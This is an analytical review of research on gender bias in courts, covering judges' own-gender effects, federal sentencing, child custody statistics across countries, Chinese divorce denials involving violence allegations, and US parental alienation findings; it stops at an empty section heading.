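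Defendants won about 45 per cent of the time. The researchers report that defendants were about 4 percentage points more likely to win if they shared the judge's gender. This figure is again the sum of men's and women's gains, so the average benefit of a match is about half as large. *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender*, an earlier draft (Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2021), supports this reading. In single-judge cases, defendants won 45.4 per cent of the time when their gender matched the judge's and 43.0 per cent when it did not.

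Almost all of the gain from having a male judge went to men. In the simplest version of the 2026 analysis, male defendants' win rate was 3.8 percentage points lower before female judges than before male judges, while female defendants did about equally well before both. The Chinese results look similar, with men losing more than women from having a female judge. The Kenyan figures also do not show whether female judges were too hard on men or male judges too easy on them.

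Chen and colleagues found no comparable effect for plaintiffs. They explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. When a judge shares a gender with both sides, an award moves money from one member of that group to another, and a judge who feels the defendant's loss more strongly will lean towards the defendant. If this explanation is right, the lean should be stronger when more money is at stake. The researchers found evidence consistent with this, but they could extract the amounts in only 3,420 cases.

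In the 2021 draft, Chen and colleagues explained the same pattern differently, suggesting that a judge sees an accusation against a member of the group as a threat to the group. Both explanations fit the pattern, but the researchers proposed them after finding it, and neither has yet had a strong test on new cases.

Random assignment of cases is also less certain in Kenya than in China. A court official allocates cases according to judges' workloads and calendars, but this may have become standard only after the country adopted a new constitution in 2010. The researchers found no link between judges' gender and that of the parties before or after that date, which makes deliberate matching by gender unlikely.

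Chen and colleagues estimated in-group gender bias separately for 187 judges. Most estimates were close to zero, but some judges favoured their own gender and others favoured the opposite one. Among 14 judges with statistically significant in-group bias, defendants of the judge's gender were 40 percentage points more likely to win in cases the judge decided alone. That number is probably too high, because the researchers selected these judges for their extreme results, and with 187 tests some judges will look biased by chance. The same problem affects anyone who builds a prediction model for an individual judge from a modest number of cases.

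### Why the results differ

| Study | Cases | Outcome | Average rate | Own-gender effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues, India | 5.2 million | Acquittal | 18% | 0.1 points |
| Cai and colleagues, China | 540,525 | Divorce granted | 27% | 1.2 points |
| Chen and colleagues, Kenya | 29,363 | Defendant wins | 45% | About 4 points |

Chance may account for part of the spread in these estimates. The Kenyan estimate has a 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the true effect there could plausibly be close to the Chinese one, but not as small as the Indian one.

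The evidence is mixed for another possibility, that judges favour their own gender only when gender is prominent in a case. This fits the contrast between Chinese divorces and ordinary Indian criminal cases. However, Indian judges showed no own-gender effect even in sexual assault and kidnapping cases. In Kenya, the difference between defendants and plaintiffs came from cases in which both sides had the same gender, where gender should matter least.

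Differences in judges' discretion do not explain much either. A vague divorce law leaves more room for personal views than a criminal charge that the prosecution must prove. But the Chinese effect was no larger in cases without clear legal grounds, and the Indian results for rare surnames show that criminal judges have discretion too.

The Chinese effect was weaker in regions with more traditional attitudes to gender. Cai and colleagues suggest that such attitudes discourage female judges from openly favouring women. This might also explain why India shows no effect, but it is hard to test with only three countries, which also differ in law, type of case and period.

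Publication bias may exaggerate the contrast between the findings from India and those of earlier research. Journals are more likely to accept striking results, and researchers may abandon projects that find no effect. Ash and colleagues examined nine earlier studies of in-group bias by gender, race, ethnicity or religion. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, and many results were barely statistically significant. Ash and colleagues estimated that a study with a small, non-significant positive result was only 3 per cent as likely to be published as one with a significant result. After posting their paper, they heard from more than one researcher who had dropped a similar project when early results showed no effect.

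Studies with different outcomes can be compared by dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between cases. The nine studies had an average effect of 0.24 on this scale, which fell to 0.046 after a correction for missing studies. The new results from China and Kenya, at about 0.03 and 0.08, are close to the corrected average, and India's is at the low end. Nine studies are too few for a precise correction, but they give good reason to expect small effects in courts that nobody has studied yet.

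### Party and federal sentencing

Judges also differ in their political views, which researchers usually infer from the party of the president who appointed them. Cohen and Yang (2018), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, linked 546,916 American federal cases from 1999 to 2015 to about 1,400 judges. Many federal courts assign cases by a form of random draw, and Cohen and Yang confirmed that Republican and Democratic appointees in the same court received similar defendants.

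Both Democratic and Republican appointees gave women shorter sentences than similar men. The gap was about 12 months under Democratic appointees and 2.0 months wider under Republican appointees. Also controlling for the final offence level on the guideline grid reduced that 2.0-month difference to 1.7 months.

The estimates suggest that Republican appointees are mainly harsher towards men, rather than more lenient towards women. When the analysis compares judges within each court, Republican appointees gave non-Black men sentences 2.4 months longer than Democratic appointees did. Their gender gap was 1.8 months larger, so they also gave non-Black women slightly longer sentences, by about 0.6 months.

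Judges' other traits vary with the appointing president's party. For example, women made up 26.5 per cent of the Democratic appointees and 15.7 per cent of the Republican ones. Cohen and Yang report that none of the judge's gender, race or past work as a prosecutor fully explains the difference between Democratic and Republican appointees. They also found smaller gender gaps among judges with more experience on the bench.

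After the *Booker* ruling in 2005, the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees more than doubled, to 1.8 months, though the statistical evidence for this increase is weak. Starr found that the overall gender gap barely changed over the same period. Both findings can be true because the two groups of judges can diverge while the average gap stays the same.

Cohen and Yang could match only about half of all federal cases to a judge. Sentences without prison were especially hard to match because many look identical in the records. The average sentence in their data was 59 months, compared with 47 in all federal cases. Since women avoid prison more often than men, the study misses many of the decisions in which leniency towards women matters most.

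Party accounts for a small part of the overall gap. The researchers estimate that raising the share of Republican appointees by 10 percentage points would widen the gender gap by about 2 per cent. Most of the gap exists under both parties' appointees, so it must come from a bias they share, decisions by prosecutors, or differences between men's and women's cases.

### Women judges and sex discrimination claims

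A judge's gender may also affect how the judge decides sex discrimination claims. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Boyd, Epstein and Martin compared the votes of male and female judges on American federal appeal courts in 13 areas of law, using matching to pair votes from cases with similar recorded facts. They found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to side with the person alleging discrimination.

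Appeal judges usually sit in panels of three, which let the researchers study how judges influence each other. Male judges were more likely to support the discrimination claim when a woman sat with them. Boyd and her co-authors see this as a sign that female judges bring relevant knowledge or experience that their male colleagues find persuasive. If so, a study that only compares men's votes with women's will understate the effect of appointing women, because some of that effect appears in men's votes.

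Testing 13 areas of law gives a fair chance of finding a difference in one of them by luck. However, sex discrimination is the area where most theories would predict a difference, and the panel result is in the same direction. The study is also limited because appeals are a small and unusual share of disputes, and matching cannot adjust for facts that the records omit. The 10-point difference also does not show whether female judges accept too many claims or male judges too few.

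### Beliefs about gender roles

A judge's gender and party are rough guides to what the judge believes. *Expertise Fails to Attenuate Gendered Biases in Judicial Decision-Making* (2019) describes an experiment by Andrea Miller in which several hundred American trial judges and several hundred lay people decided hypothetical cases, one about child custody and one about workplace discrimination. Miller varied the gender of the people in the cases and asked participants directly how far they supported traditional gender roles.

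Support for traditional gender roles was associated with decisions that disadvantaged fathers in the custody case and women in the workplace case. The belief that women should care for children and men should earn can therefore harm either sex, depending on the dispute. Research on only one type of case might give the impression that judges are biased against only one sex. The judges were at least as susceptible to these influences as the lay people, despite their legal training and experience.

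Because Miller controlled the facts, hidden differences between men's and women's cases cannot explain the results, as they can in studies of court records. But Miller did not assign the judges' beliefs, so something related to those beliefs, such as age or religion, may have influenced the decisions. The judges also read short summaries and knew that no real family or employee would be affected. In court they would hear witnesses and lawyers, have more time and face a possible appeal, which could make them more careful. But they might also be tired or rushed, which could make them rely more on stereotypes.

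In the 2021 draft of their research on real Kenyan cases, Chen and colleagues scored each judge for gender slant, meaning how strongly the judge's writing linked men with careers and women with family. Female defendants won about 1.5 percentage points less often before judges whose scores were one standard deviation higher, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second score, for how strongly a judge's writing linked women with negative words, gave a similar result with somewhat firmer evidence. Neither score had a clear effect on female plaintiffs. Other researchers have used slant scores to study the opinions of American appeal judges.

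## Who gets custody after separation, and what the figures show

Custody arrangements determine where children live after their parents separate and who makes major decisions about them. Lehmann and Barvíková (2024) point out in *Dynamika vyjednávání o uspořádání péče o děti po rozchodu či rozvodu rodičů*, a Czech study of how parents negotiate these arrangements, that in most of Europe children still live mainly with their mother. A popular explanation is that courts favour mothers, while a rival claim is that fathers who ask for custody usually get it.

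The case for the first claim also depends on what happens before trial. *Fathers Bear the Brunt of Gender Bias in Family Courts*, an article by a fathers' advocate, argues that mothers usually get temporary custody and that judges are then reluctant to move the children again. Some fathers run out of money or hope and sign an agreement, which courts record as uncontested. If this happens often, counting only the cases that fathers lose in court will miss most of the unfairness.

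The psychologist Phyllis Chesler, by contrast, writes that fathers who fight for custody win it 70 per cent of the time, even if they have been absent or violent, and that an official report from Massachusetts confirmed this figure. Goodman (2004), in *Mothers and Children*, likewise puts the success rate of fathers who contest custody at 50 to 75 per cent. On this view, mothers usually have custody because few fathers ask for it. Goodman cites a study of Utah decisions between 1970 and 1993 in which only 13 per cent of fathers sought it.

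### The best-interests test

Under common law, fathers had the right to custody. Massachusetts gave parents equal rights in 1855. Courts in many American states later applied the *tender years* doctrine, a presumption that young children belonged with their mother. States gradually replaced it with the *best-interests test*, under which a judge asks which arrangement would serve the child best, whatever the parents' gender.

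Michigan adopted a gender-blind version of the test in 1970, but an article from the State Bar of Michigan argues that courts there continued to treat fathers unfairly. By contrast, *Child Custody Law Needs a Course Correction* describes how mothers lost bargaining power as the tender years doctrine disappeared.

The "best interests" test leaves judges a lot of discretion. In the late 1980s, for example, no Massachusetts statute listed the factors a judge had to consider in a custody case, and the appeal courts had said little about what the test meant.

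*Legal custody* is the right to take part in major decisions about a child, such as those about schooling and medical care. *Physical custody* concerns where the child lives. Parents can share legal custody while the child lives almost entirely with one of them, so "joint custody" in a statistic does not necessarily mean that the child spends substantial time living with each parent.

### Custody shares by country

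Czech law uses the best-interests test and does not distinguish between mothers and fathers. But *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) quotes justice ministry figures showing that mothers received sole custody in 86.6 per cent of cases in 2012 and 64.5 per cent in 2024. Spain has changed even faster, according to the national statistics office's annual *Estadística de Nulidades, Separaciones y Divorcios* (INE, 2018) and INE's figures for 2025.

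| Country and year | Mother | Both parents | Father or someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, 2012 | 86.6% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Czechia, 2024 | 64.5% | 27.4% | 8.1% |
| Spain, 2017 | 65.0% | 30.2% | 4.8% |
| Spain, 2025 | 45.3% | 50.8% | 3.9% |

The Spanish figures cover different-sex couples. The 2017 figures include legal separations as well as divorces, but this should make little difference because separations are now only about 3 per cent of the total.

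In both countries, shared custody accounted for almost all of the decline in mothers' share. Spanish fathers got sole custody in 4.4 per cent of cases in 2017 and 3.4 per cent in 2025. In Czechia, courts gave custody to the father in 1,396 first decisions in 2000 and 1,937 in 2019, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *Rozhodnutí soudů v řízení o nezletilých dětech ve vybraných letech*. Over the same period, decisions for joint or alternating care rose from 233 to 4,559.

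National averages hide large regional differences. Both parents got custody in 36.3 per cent of divorces in Extremadura in 2025, according to the Instituto de Estadística de Extremadura's *Estadística de Nulidades, Separaciones y Divorcios*. IAEST's *Estadística de Nulidades, separaciones y divorcios* (2025) reports 55.3 per cent for Aragon in 2024, a figure that includes separations. Some Spanish regions have their own family law, so the gap may not come from judges' attitudes.

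According to Lehmann and Barvíková, estimates of the share of children in Scandinavia in roughly equal care after a separation range from 25 to 45 per cent. Older American figures look more like recent Czech ones. *Dads Stay Involved After Divorce* summarises a study by the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby and the legal scholar Robert Mnookin, in which about 70 per cent of children lived with their mother, a sixth split their time between both homes and 10 per cent lived mainly with their father.

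These categories don't show exactly how a child's time is divided. A Czech child in the mother's sole custody may spend nearly half the time with the father if the court orders extended contact, and "alternating care" doesn't have to mean equal time. Czech law stopped distinguishing between these forms of care in January 2026, and judges now set the ratio of time instead. Later figures will therefore be hard to compare with earlier ones.

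### Why outcome figures and success rates mislead

Most of these outcomes began as agreements between the parents. In Spain, 81.6 per cent of divorces in 2023 were uncontested, according to INE's *Separaciones y divorcios 2023* (2024). Three quarters of Czech custody rulings are based on an agreement. The judge approves the agreement, and the case is recorded in the statistics as a court decision.

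Overall custody figures can be a poor guide to how judges decide, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 couples with children separate and 900 of them settle, with the mother becoming the main carer in 80 per cent of the settlements. Judges decide the other 100 cases and choose each parent equally often.

- Settled cases with the mother as main carer: 900 × 0.8 = 720
- Decided cases with the mother as main carer: 100 × 0.5 = 50
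- Mother's share of all cases: 770 ÷ 1,000 = 77 per cent

Mothers are the main carers in 77 per cent of cases, although the judges show no preference. Even if the judges had chosen the father in all 100 disputes, mothers would still be the main carers in 72 per cent of cases.

The success rate of fathers who go to trial can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding bias against them. Suppose judges give custody to 95 per cent of mothers who did most of the childcare before the separation, but to only 70 per cent of fathers who did. Suppose also that when the parents had shared the care equally, judges choose the mother nine times out of ten. Lawyers who know this will advise fathers who shared the care equally to settle. If only fathers who had been the main carer go to trial, fathers will win 70 per cent of trials even though the judges are biased against them.

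Conversely, fathers can lose most of their trials before fair judges if those with weak cases insist on a hearing while mothers concede when the father's case is strong. A success rate is informative only alongside some measure of how strong the cases were.

### The Massachusetts study

The figure of 70 per cent comes from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Gender Bias Study of the Court System in Massachusetts* (1990), which reprints a report that a committee completed in 1989. The committee concluded that when a father actively pursued custody, he got primary or joint physical custody in "over 70%" of cases. A representative of a group called Concerned Fathers had told the committee that mothers got physical custody in over 90 per cent of contested cases, but he could not substantiate this, and the two documents he cited contained no such statistics.

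The committee's largest source was a survey of family lawyers, who reported on more than 2,100 cases from the previous five years in which they had represented a father seeking custody. The committee also used two samples of court records from Middlesex County.

| Source | Cases in which the father sought custody | Father | Joint | Mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' survey | Over 2,100 | 29% | 65% | 7% |
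| Middlesex, 1978–1984 | 57 | 67% | 3.5% | 23% |
| Middlesex, 1978–1981 | About 40 | 41% | 38% | 15% |

The first two rows show physical custody. The third uses the categories of sole and joint custody. In a few of the Middlesex cases, the child went to someone else or the court made another arrangement. The committee did not explain how it arrived at "over 70%", but the figure is close to the 70.5 per cent in the second row and lower than the totals in the other two rows.

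The lawyers' survey is large, but it relies on lawyers' memories of cases going back five years. It also covers only fathers who had found a lawyer and decided to seek custody. Neither the survey nor the court samples separated judges' rulings from settlements, so they do not show how often fathers win when a judge decides.

The figures for joint physical custody also differ sharply, from 65 per cent of outcomes in the survey to 3.5 per cent in the later Middlesex sample. Massachusetts first recognised shared custody in its statutes in 1981, so part of the difference may be a real change over time. Some lawyers may also have counted joint legal custody. In the later Middlesex sample, parents shared legal custody in 39.5 per cent of cases, although the child nearly always lived mainly with one of them. In the earlier sample, researchers recorded a similar share, 38 per cent, as "joint", which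 suggests that they were counting legal custody.

The court records are more reliable on this point, but only 57 of the 700 cases were relevant, so the true share of these fathers who became the main carer could plausibly be from 54 to 78 per cent. The files also did not show who had looked after the children before the divorce.

Later writers overstated the finding. Goodman and Chesler describe fathers as winning, although most of the fathers' "wins" in the survey were joint custody. By the same measure, mothers won 72 per cent of those cases, getting either primary or joint custody. Fathers became the main carer in 29 per cent of the surveyed cases, the same share in which they had been the main carer beforehand. It is unclear from the report whether these were the same men, but the matching figures do not suggest that fathers were routinely taking children from mothers who had raised them.

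These fathers were also unusual, since fathers sought custody in only 8 per cent of the Middlesex cases and, by the committee's rough estimate, 9 per cent of cases statewide. Their results therefore do not show what would happen if other fathers sought custody.

The committee also cited figures from Los Angeles County, where fathers who sought sole custody obtained it in 63 per cent of cases in 1977, up from 37 per cent in 1972. The rise could mean that judges had become more open to fathers, or that fathers with stronger cases had begun to apply. A national survey of published appeal decisions from 1982, also cited by the committee, found that fathers obtained custody in 51 per cent.

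The committee also concluded that courts held mothers to a higher standard than fathers in contested cases. Half of the family judges it surveyed agreed that mothers should be at home when their children return from school, and 46 per cent agreed that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works. Over half of the lawyers said that a mother dating or living with a new partner at least sometimes had a significant effect on custody, while 36 per cent said the same about fathers.

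This is good evidence that many judges held stereotyped views, but weaker evidence of how those views affected rulings. A judge who disapproves of working mothers may penalise one who has a job. The same judge may believe that fathers should go out to work, and give custody to a mother who stays at home. In Miller's later experiment with invented cases, traditional beliefs worked against the father.

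### Appeal rulings in Spain

*Gender Disparities in Child Custody Sentencing in Spain* (Riera, Solans and colleagues, 2023) analyses 1,884 Spanish appeal rulings from 2015 to 2020, which a University of Zaragoza project had collected and labelled by hand. The labels cover the gender of the judge and both parents, the type of custody each parent requested, and any request about child maintenance or the family home. They also show which of four legal principles and eight kinds of fact the court relied on, such as the children's wishes or each parent's earlier role in their care.

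An appeal counted as won if the court granted the type of custody requested, which happened in 17.8 per cent of cases. Men brought 60 per cent of the appeals and won more often than women, but 82 per cent of the men asked for joint custody, whereas 86 per cent of the women asked for sole custody.

| Request | Women's success rate | Men's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sole custody | 14.1% | 11.4% |
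| Joint custody | 15.7% | 22.0% |
| All appeals | 14.3% | 20.1% |

Men's overall success rate was almost 6 percentage points higher than women's. That gap was statistically significant, but the gaps within each of the two types of request were not. Much of the men's advantage came from asking more often for joint custody, which courts granted more readily. If men had made the same mix of requests as women and kept their own success rate for each type, they would have won about 12.8 per cent of their appeals, slightly less than women did.

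This does not prove that the courts treated men and women equally. Only about 100 women appealed for joint custody, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between their chances and men's. Riera and colleagues also paired appeals by women with similar appeals by men. Women did slightly better than men in the pairs seeking sole custody. For joint custody, the results depended on how they measured similarity.

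The researchers also trained a program to classify appeals as won or lost, and it did about equally well whether or not it was given the appellant's gender. That is only weak evidence against bias, because the program was also given the arguments that the court cited in its ruling. If a judge gives more weight to a mother's past care than to a father's, the bias may already be in those arguments.

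Outcomes differed more clearly by the judge's gender. Female judges granted 20.6 per cent of appeals and male judges 16.2 per cent. The gap was statistically significant for sole custody requests (16.7 against 11.6 per cent) but not for joint custody. Both men and women had a better chance before a female judge, so the difference does not suggest that judges favoured parents of their own gender. According to the study, Spanish courts assign judges at random, and male and female judges received almost the same mix of sole and joint requests. But the study did not examine the gender of the other judges when a panel heard the appeal.

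Appeal rulings also leave out most custody disputes. Riera and colleagues' figures imply that Spanish courts made more than 10,000 first rulings on custody in contested divorces in 2021 alone. Parents who accepted the first ruling, or could not afford to challenge it, are missing from the data. Those who appealed had usually lost something in the first court, so their success rate measures how often a higher court changes the first ruling. Men might win more appeals because the first judges had treated them unfairly, or because they chose their appeals more carefully. It is also unclear how the Zaragoza project selected the rulings.

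### Competing explanations

Several explanations for mothers' larger share of custody can be true at once. *Gender Bias Against Fathers in Custody?*, an article from the early 1990s about a similar inquiry in Vermont, stresses the difference between bias in outcomes and bias in the process that leads to them.

The Massachusetts committee thought that custody depended mainly on who had cared for the children before the divorce. Most parents agreed to continue the existing arrangement, and most judges gave it some weight. A rule that favours the main carer will usually favour mothers, but it is not biased if judges apply it equally to fathers who did most of the care. A father may still find it unfair, especially if the couple had agreed that he would earn the money while the mother looked after the children.

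Past care cannot easily explain the recent changes, however. The share of cases in which mothers got sole custody fell by 22 percentage points in Czechia in twelve years and by about 20 in Spain in eight. The way couples divide childcare probably did not change as quickly. In Czechia, part of the reason may be that the Constitutional Court now treats alternating care as the default if both parents can meet the child's needs and certain other conditions hold.

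What parents ask for also matters. In Lehmann and Barvíková's study, which used a survey of 1,978 separated Czech parents and 42 long interviews, women most often wanted sole custody. Men who now shared care equally had mostly wanted a shared arrangement from the start, and many believed their former partner had too. But women in equal arrangements mostly said that they had preferred sole custody and that the father had wanted alternating care. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of parents in different arrangements, so it can't show how common each preference is among Czech parents in general.

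What parents ask for depends partly on what they expect from the courts. Some of the Czech mothers had accepted alternating care to avoid a court battle, without ever telling the father that they wanted sole custody. Some fathers had not bothered to say what they wanted because they thought the mother would only agree to sole custody. A court file that records only the final agreement will show none of these concessions.

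Expecting courts to be biased can affect custody settlements even when the expectation is wrong. HuffPost's *Are Custody Decisions Biased in Favor of Mothers?* describes research in which both men and women favoured equal custody but seemed to believe that the legal system was biased, and the researchers warned that this belief alone could influence settlements. In Massachusetts, a quarter of family lawyers thought that fathers seeking custody rarely or never received fair consideration, and several fathers said their lawyers had strongly advised them not to try. One lawyer wrote that the wife would get physical custody "100% of the time", yet reported five cases in which a father had sought custody, all of which ended in joint physical custody.

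Judges' own preferences are the hardest factor to measure. They directly affect only the minority of cases that parents cannot settle, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gap in custody shares unless they also influence settlements. A small preference could have a large effect on settlements if lawyers exaggerate it when advising clients.

A direct test of gender bias would compare mothers who had done most of the childcare with fathers who had done the same, in cases that went to a judge. Researchers would need to know what each parent had asked for and been offered before the hearing. They would also have to account for allegations of violence or of turning a child against the other parent, which can outweigh past care in a judge's decision.

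## Allegations of violence in divorce and custody cases

An allegation of violence can affect whether a court grants a divorce and where the children live afterwards. In China, Ethan Michelson found that women who told a court their husbands had beaten them were no more likely to get a divorce than other women. In the United States, Joan Meier found that mothers who accused a father of abuse often lost custody to him, but other researchers dispute her results. In both countries, researchers seldom know which allegations were true.

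The rate at which courts accept allegations of abuse does not show how often they decide correctly. In a hypothetical example, two courts each hear 100 allegations and accept 40. In the first court, 40 allegations were true and the judges accepted exactly those. In the second, 90 were true and the judges wrongly rejected 50. A study of acceptance rates would find no difference between the two courts.

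Researchers also depend on what judges choose to write. A judge may leave out an allegation that a parent dropped, or one that seemed irrelevant to the ruling. If judges tend to omit allegations they find weak, their written decisions will make courts look more willing to believe accusers than they are.

### Divorce petitions in Henan and Zhejiang

Michelson's book *Decoupling* examines almost 150,000 divorce decisions from two Chinese provinces, Henan, which is poorer and more agricultural, and Zhejiang, on the richer east coast. The decisions date from 2009 to 2015 in Henan and from 2009 to 2016 in Zhejiang. Programs downloaded them from court websites and extracted the facts and outcomes (Michelson, 2022, *Studying Judicial Decision-Making*). Nobody can extend the study to later years in the same way, because China's Supreme People's Court banned the online publication of divorce decisions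 from October 2016.

The websites left out most cases that ended in mediation or withdrawal. Courts also differed in how much they published, and *Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions*, a study of about a million documents from Henan, found wide variation within the province in 2014. Michelson compared the samples with other data on the courts and concluded that they represent contested rulings reasonably well. The main analysis also compares men and women within the same court, so differences in publication between courts should matter less.

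Michelson concentrated on first petitions. Chinese courts usually deny these and grant most later ones, but relatively few people return after a denial. The plaintiff's sex was known in 54,200 first-petition rulings from Henan but only 8,626 from Zhejiang, about a sixth of that province's total. Women filed two thirds of these petitions, and Michelson (2022), in *Divorce Denials*, reports how often courts denied them:

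| Courts | Women's petitions denied | Men's petitions denied |
|---|---|---|
| Henan, rural | 66% | 53% |
| Henan, urban | 69% | 71% |
| Henan, all | 67% | 56% |
| Zhejiang, rural | 86% | 71% |
| Zhejiang, urban | 79% | 74% |
| Zhejiang, all | 84% | 72% |

Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that Chinese judges granted wives' petitions slightly more often than husbands'. Their main analysis left out cases heard by a panel of judges, which may explain part of the difference. Courts use panels when they have to summon a missing defendant by public notice. In Henan, such cases made up 19 per cent of men's petitions and 9 per cent of women's. Men usually won these cases, so leaving them out excludes many of men's successful petitions.

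The defendant's response explains much of the gap in Henan. Husbands opposed divorce more often than wives did, and when a defendant objected, courts denied about 85 per cent of petitions in Henan and 93 per cent in Zhejiang, with almost no difference between male and female plaintiffs. Among cases from the same court and year, women's petitions were more likely to fail than men's, by 9 percentage points in Henan and 11 in Zhejiang. Controlling for allegations of violence, the defendant's response and other case facts reduced the gaps to 3 and 6 points. The remaining gaps came entirely from rural courts.

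The remaining gap was widest when the defendant did not take part. In Zhejiang cases with a missing defendant, the estimated chance of a denial was 61 per cent for female plaintiffs and 37 per cent for male plaintiffs. Michelson suggests that judges were more likely to believe men than women who said their spouse had disappeared. The cases could also have differed in ways the study did not measure, such as how long the spouse had been gone or how thoroughly anyone had searched.

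### The effect of alleging violence

Almost 40 per cent of the women who filed for divorce alleged domestic violence. The Supreme People's Court said in 2001 that judges should not deny a divorce when a spouse has committed such wrongdoing, so Chinese law should have helped the women who could prove their allegations.

Courts in Henan denied 72 per cent of first petitions that alleged violence, and courts in Zhejiang denied 86 per cent. Before controlling for the defendant's response, these petitions were 9 percentage points more likely to fail than others in Henan and 4 points more likely in Zhejiang. Most of this difference arose because defendants accused of violence more often opposed the divorce. With all the controls, an allegation raised the likelihood of denial by only about 1 point.

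According to *How Judges Gaslight Domestic Violence Victims in Divorce Trials* (Michelson, 2022), when plaintiffs alleged domestic violence, judges granted fewer than 2 per cent of the divorce petitions because of the violence. Only 18 per cent of the judges' reasons in these cases contained any word connected with it. Some judges treated beatings as ordinary quarrels, or cited the husband's apology and his wish to stay married as signs that the marriage could recover. The data do not show how strong each plaintiff's evidence was, and a few well-documented cases could have succeeded without changing the average much.

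Michelson also argues that judges took men's allegations more seriously than women's. In Henan, among people seeking divorce who alleged violence, women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to be refused. Among those who did not allege violence, the gap was only 2 points. This is weak evidence because, as Michelson acknowledges, the program that identified allegations sometimes attributed a wife's allegation to the husband who had filed for divorce. Some of the men counted as alleging violence may therefore have been accused of it.

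### Caseloads and patriarchal beliefs

Michelson attributes the denials mainly to pressure on judges and patriarchal beliefs. In 2015 the average judge in Zhejiang closed 218 cases, more than twice the national average. Denying a first petition saves time, since the judge can use standard wording and does not have to divide property or decide custody. Chinese courts also evaluate judges on their speed and on whether their rulings lead to unrest. Judges may fear that a violent man will attack someone if they end his marriage against his will.

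Two patterns fit this explanation. Courts denied more petitions in Zhejiang than in Henan, and the caseload per judge was perhaps three times as high in Zhejiang. Courts were also more likely to deny a divorce when the couple had both children and property, which make a case slower to decide. These pressures can disadvantage women even if judges are not prejudiced against them, because husbands are more likely than wives to oppose a divorce and judges may be more afraid of husbands.

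However, caseloads cannot easily explain why women did worse than men in otherwise similar cases, because this gap appeared only in rural courts, which were less busy than urban ones.

The second explanation is that some judges see women as more likely to exaggerate violence or to seek divorce on impulse. This fits the rural pattern if such beliefs are stronger in the countryside. Michelson also notes that women's disadvantage was larger among plaintiffs who submitted evidence (5 points in Henan and 7 in Zhejiang) than among those who did not (2 points in both), and infers that judges gave men's evidence more weight. But the study did not measure judges' beliefs, and its data show only whether someone submitted evidence, not what it was. Caseloads convincingly explain the high rate of denials in general, while prejudice is a plausible but less certain explanation for the rural gender gap.

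### Custody in the same courts

Michelson also recorded who received custody when a court granted a divorce. In rural Henan, 69 per cent of mothers who had filed for divorce received custody of at least one child, compared with 80 per cent of fathers who had filed. In the province's urban courts, the figures were 73 per cent for mothers and 65 per cent for fathers. All these figures are adjusted for differences between courts and years.

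The rural gap among plaintiffs disappeared after controls for how the defendant responded, which parent had asked for custody and, above all, where the child was living. Judges usually left children where they were. In rural Henan, a plaintiff who had the child at home had an estimated 96 per cent chance of custody, compared with 38 per cent if the child was with the other parent. Rural children more often lived with their fathers, especially if they were only sons.

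This does not show that the courts treated abused mothers fairly, because some women who flee a violent home leave their children behind. In Henan, 31 per cent of plaintiffs who alleged violence had a child living with them, compared with 45 per cent of other plaintiffs. In rural courts there, plaintiffs who alleged violence were 10 percentage points less likely to receive custody, and most of that difference disappeared once the study controlled for where the child lived and the parents' requests.

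A rule that keeps children in their current home applies equally to mothers and fathers, but it can reward a parent whose violence drove the other one out. Bohren and colleagues call this kind of effect systemic discrimination. If the allegations were true, controlling for where the child lives leaves out part of the harm that the violence caused.

### Parental alienation in American courts

In the United States, the main dispute is about *parental alienation*, the claim that one parent has turned a child against the other without good reason. Richard Gardner introduced the idea in the 1980s as "parental alienation syndrome". Supporters say it describes a real form of harm to children. Critics say abusive fathers use it to discredit mothers who report them. In *Denial of Family Violence in Court*, Meier (2022) argues that leading family law scholars have ignored or marginalised years of qualitative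 research on courts that reject mothers' reports of abuse.

Meier, a law professor, led a federally funded study to test these complaints. Her team searched for all American custody opinions published online from 2005 to 2014 that involved allegations of abuse, alienation or both. Two law graduates reviewed more than 15,000 cases and coded the 4,338 that met the criteria. In *U.S. child custody outcomes in cases involving parental alienation and abuse allegations*, Meier (2020) counts a mother as losing custody if the children had lived mainly with her and the court moved them to their father.

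| Cases in which a mother accused the father of abuse | Mother lost custody |
|---|---|
| Father did not claim alienation | 26% (284 of 1,111) |
| Father claimed alienation | 50% (81 of 163) |
| Court accepted his alienation claim | 73% (60 of 82) |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. Courts also accepted fewer of the mothers' allegations when the father claimed alienation (23 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when he did not). In the cases where he claimed it, they accepted 1 of 51 allegations of child sexual abuse. When he did not claim alienation and the court accepted that he had been abusive, the mother still lost custody in 13 per cent of cases.

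Alienation claims are strongly associated with mothers losing custody, but the figures do not show that the claims caused this. Fathers may be more likely to claim alienation when they have evidence for it, or when the mother's allegation is weak. Meier acknowledges that the study could not assess whether the rulings were correct.

It is also hard to tell whether alleging abuse itself makes mothers more likely to lose custody, because the study included no cases without a claim of abuse or alienation to use for comparison. The published abstract says that such allegations "increase their risk of losing custody". The abstract posted online by Meier, Dickson and colleagues (2019), in *United States Child Custody Outcomes in Cases Involving Parental Alienation*, says more cautiously that the allegations "are associated with a risk".

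A better comparison is among the 380 mothers whom fathers accused of alienation, 44 per cent of whom lost custody. Of the 163 who had accused the father of abuse, 50 per cent lost custody. By subtraction, about 39 per cent of the other 217 did. This suggests a smaller penalty for alleging abuse than the table might imply, and the two groups' cases could still differ in other ways.

Mothers accused of alienation lost custody in 44 per cent of cases, and fathers accused of it in 28 per cent. But when the court accepted the alienation claim, mothers and fathers each lost custody 71 per cent of the time. They also won at similar rates in cases without abuse allegations.

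If courts are biased, then, the bias probably affects which alienation claims they believe rather than what they do after believing one. The key evidence is thin, because the study included only 17 fathers who had accused a mother of abuse, faced a claim of alienation and started with the children in their care. Five of them (29 per cent) lost custody, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 13 and 53 per cent.

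### The challenge from Harman and Lorandos

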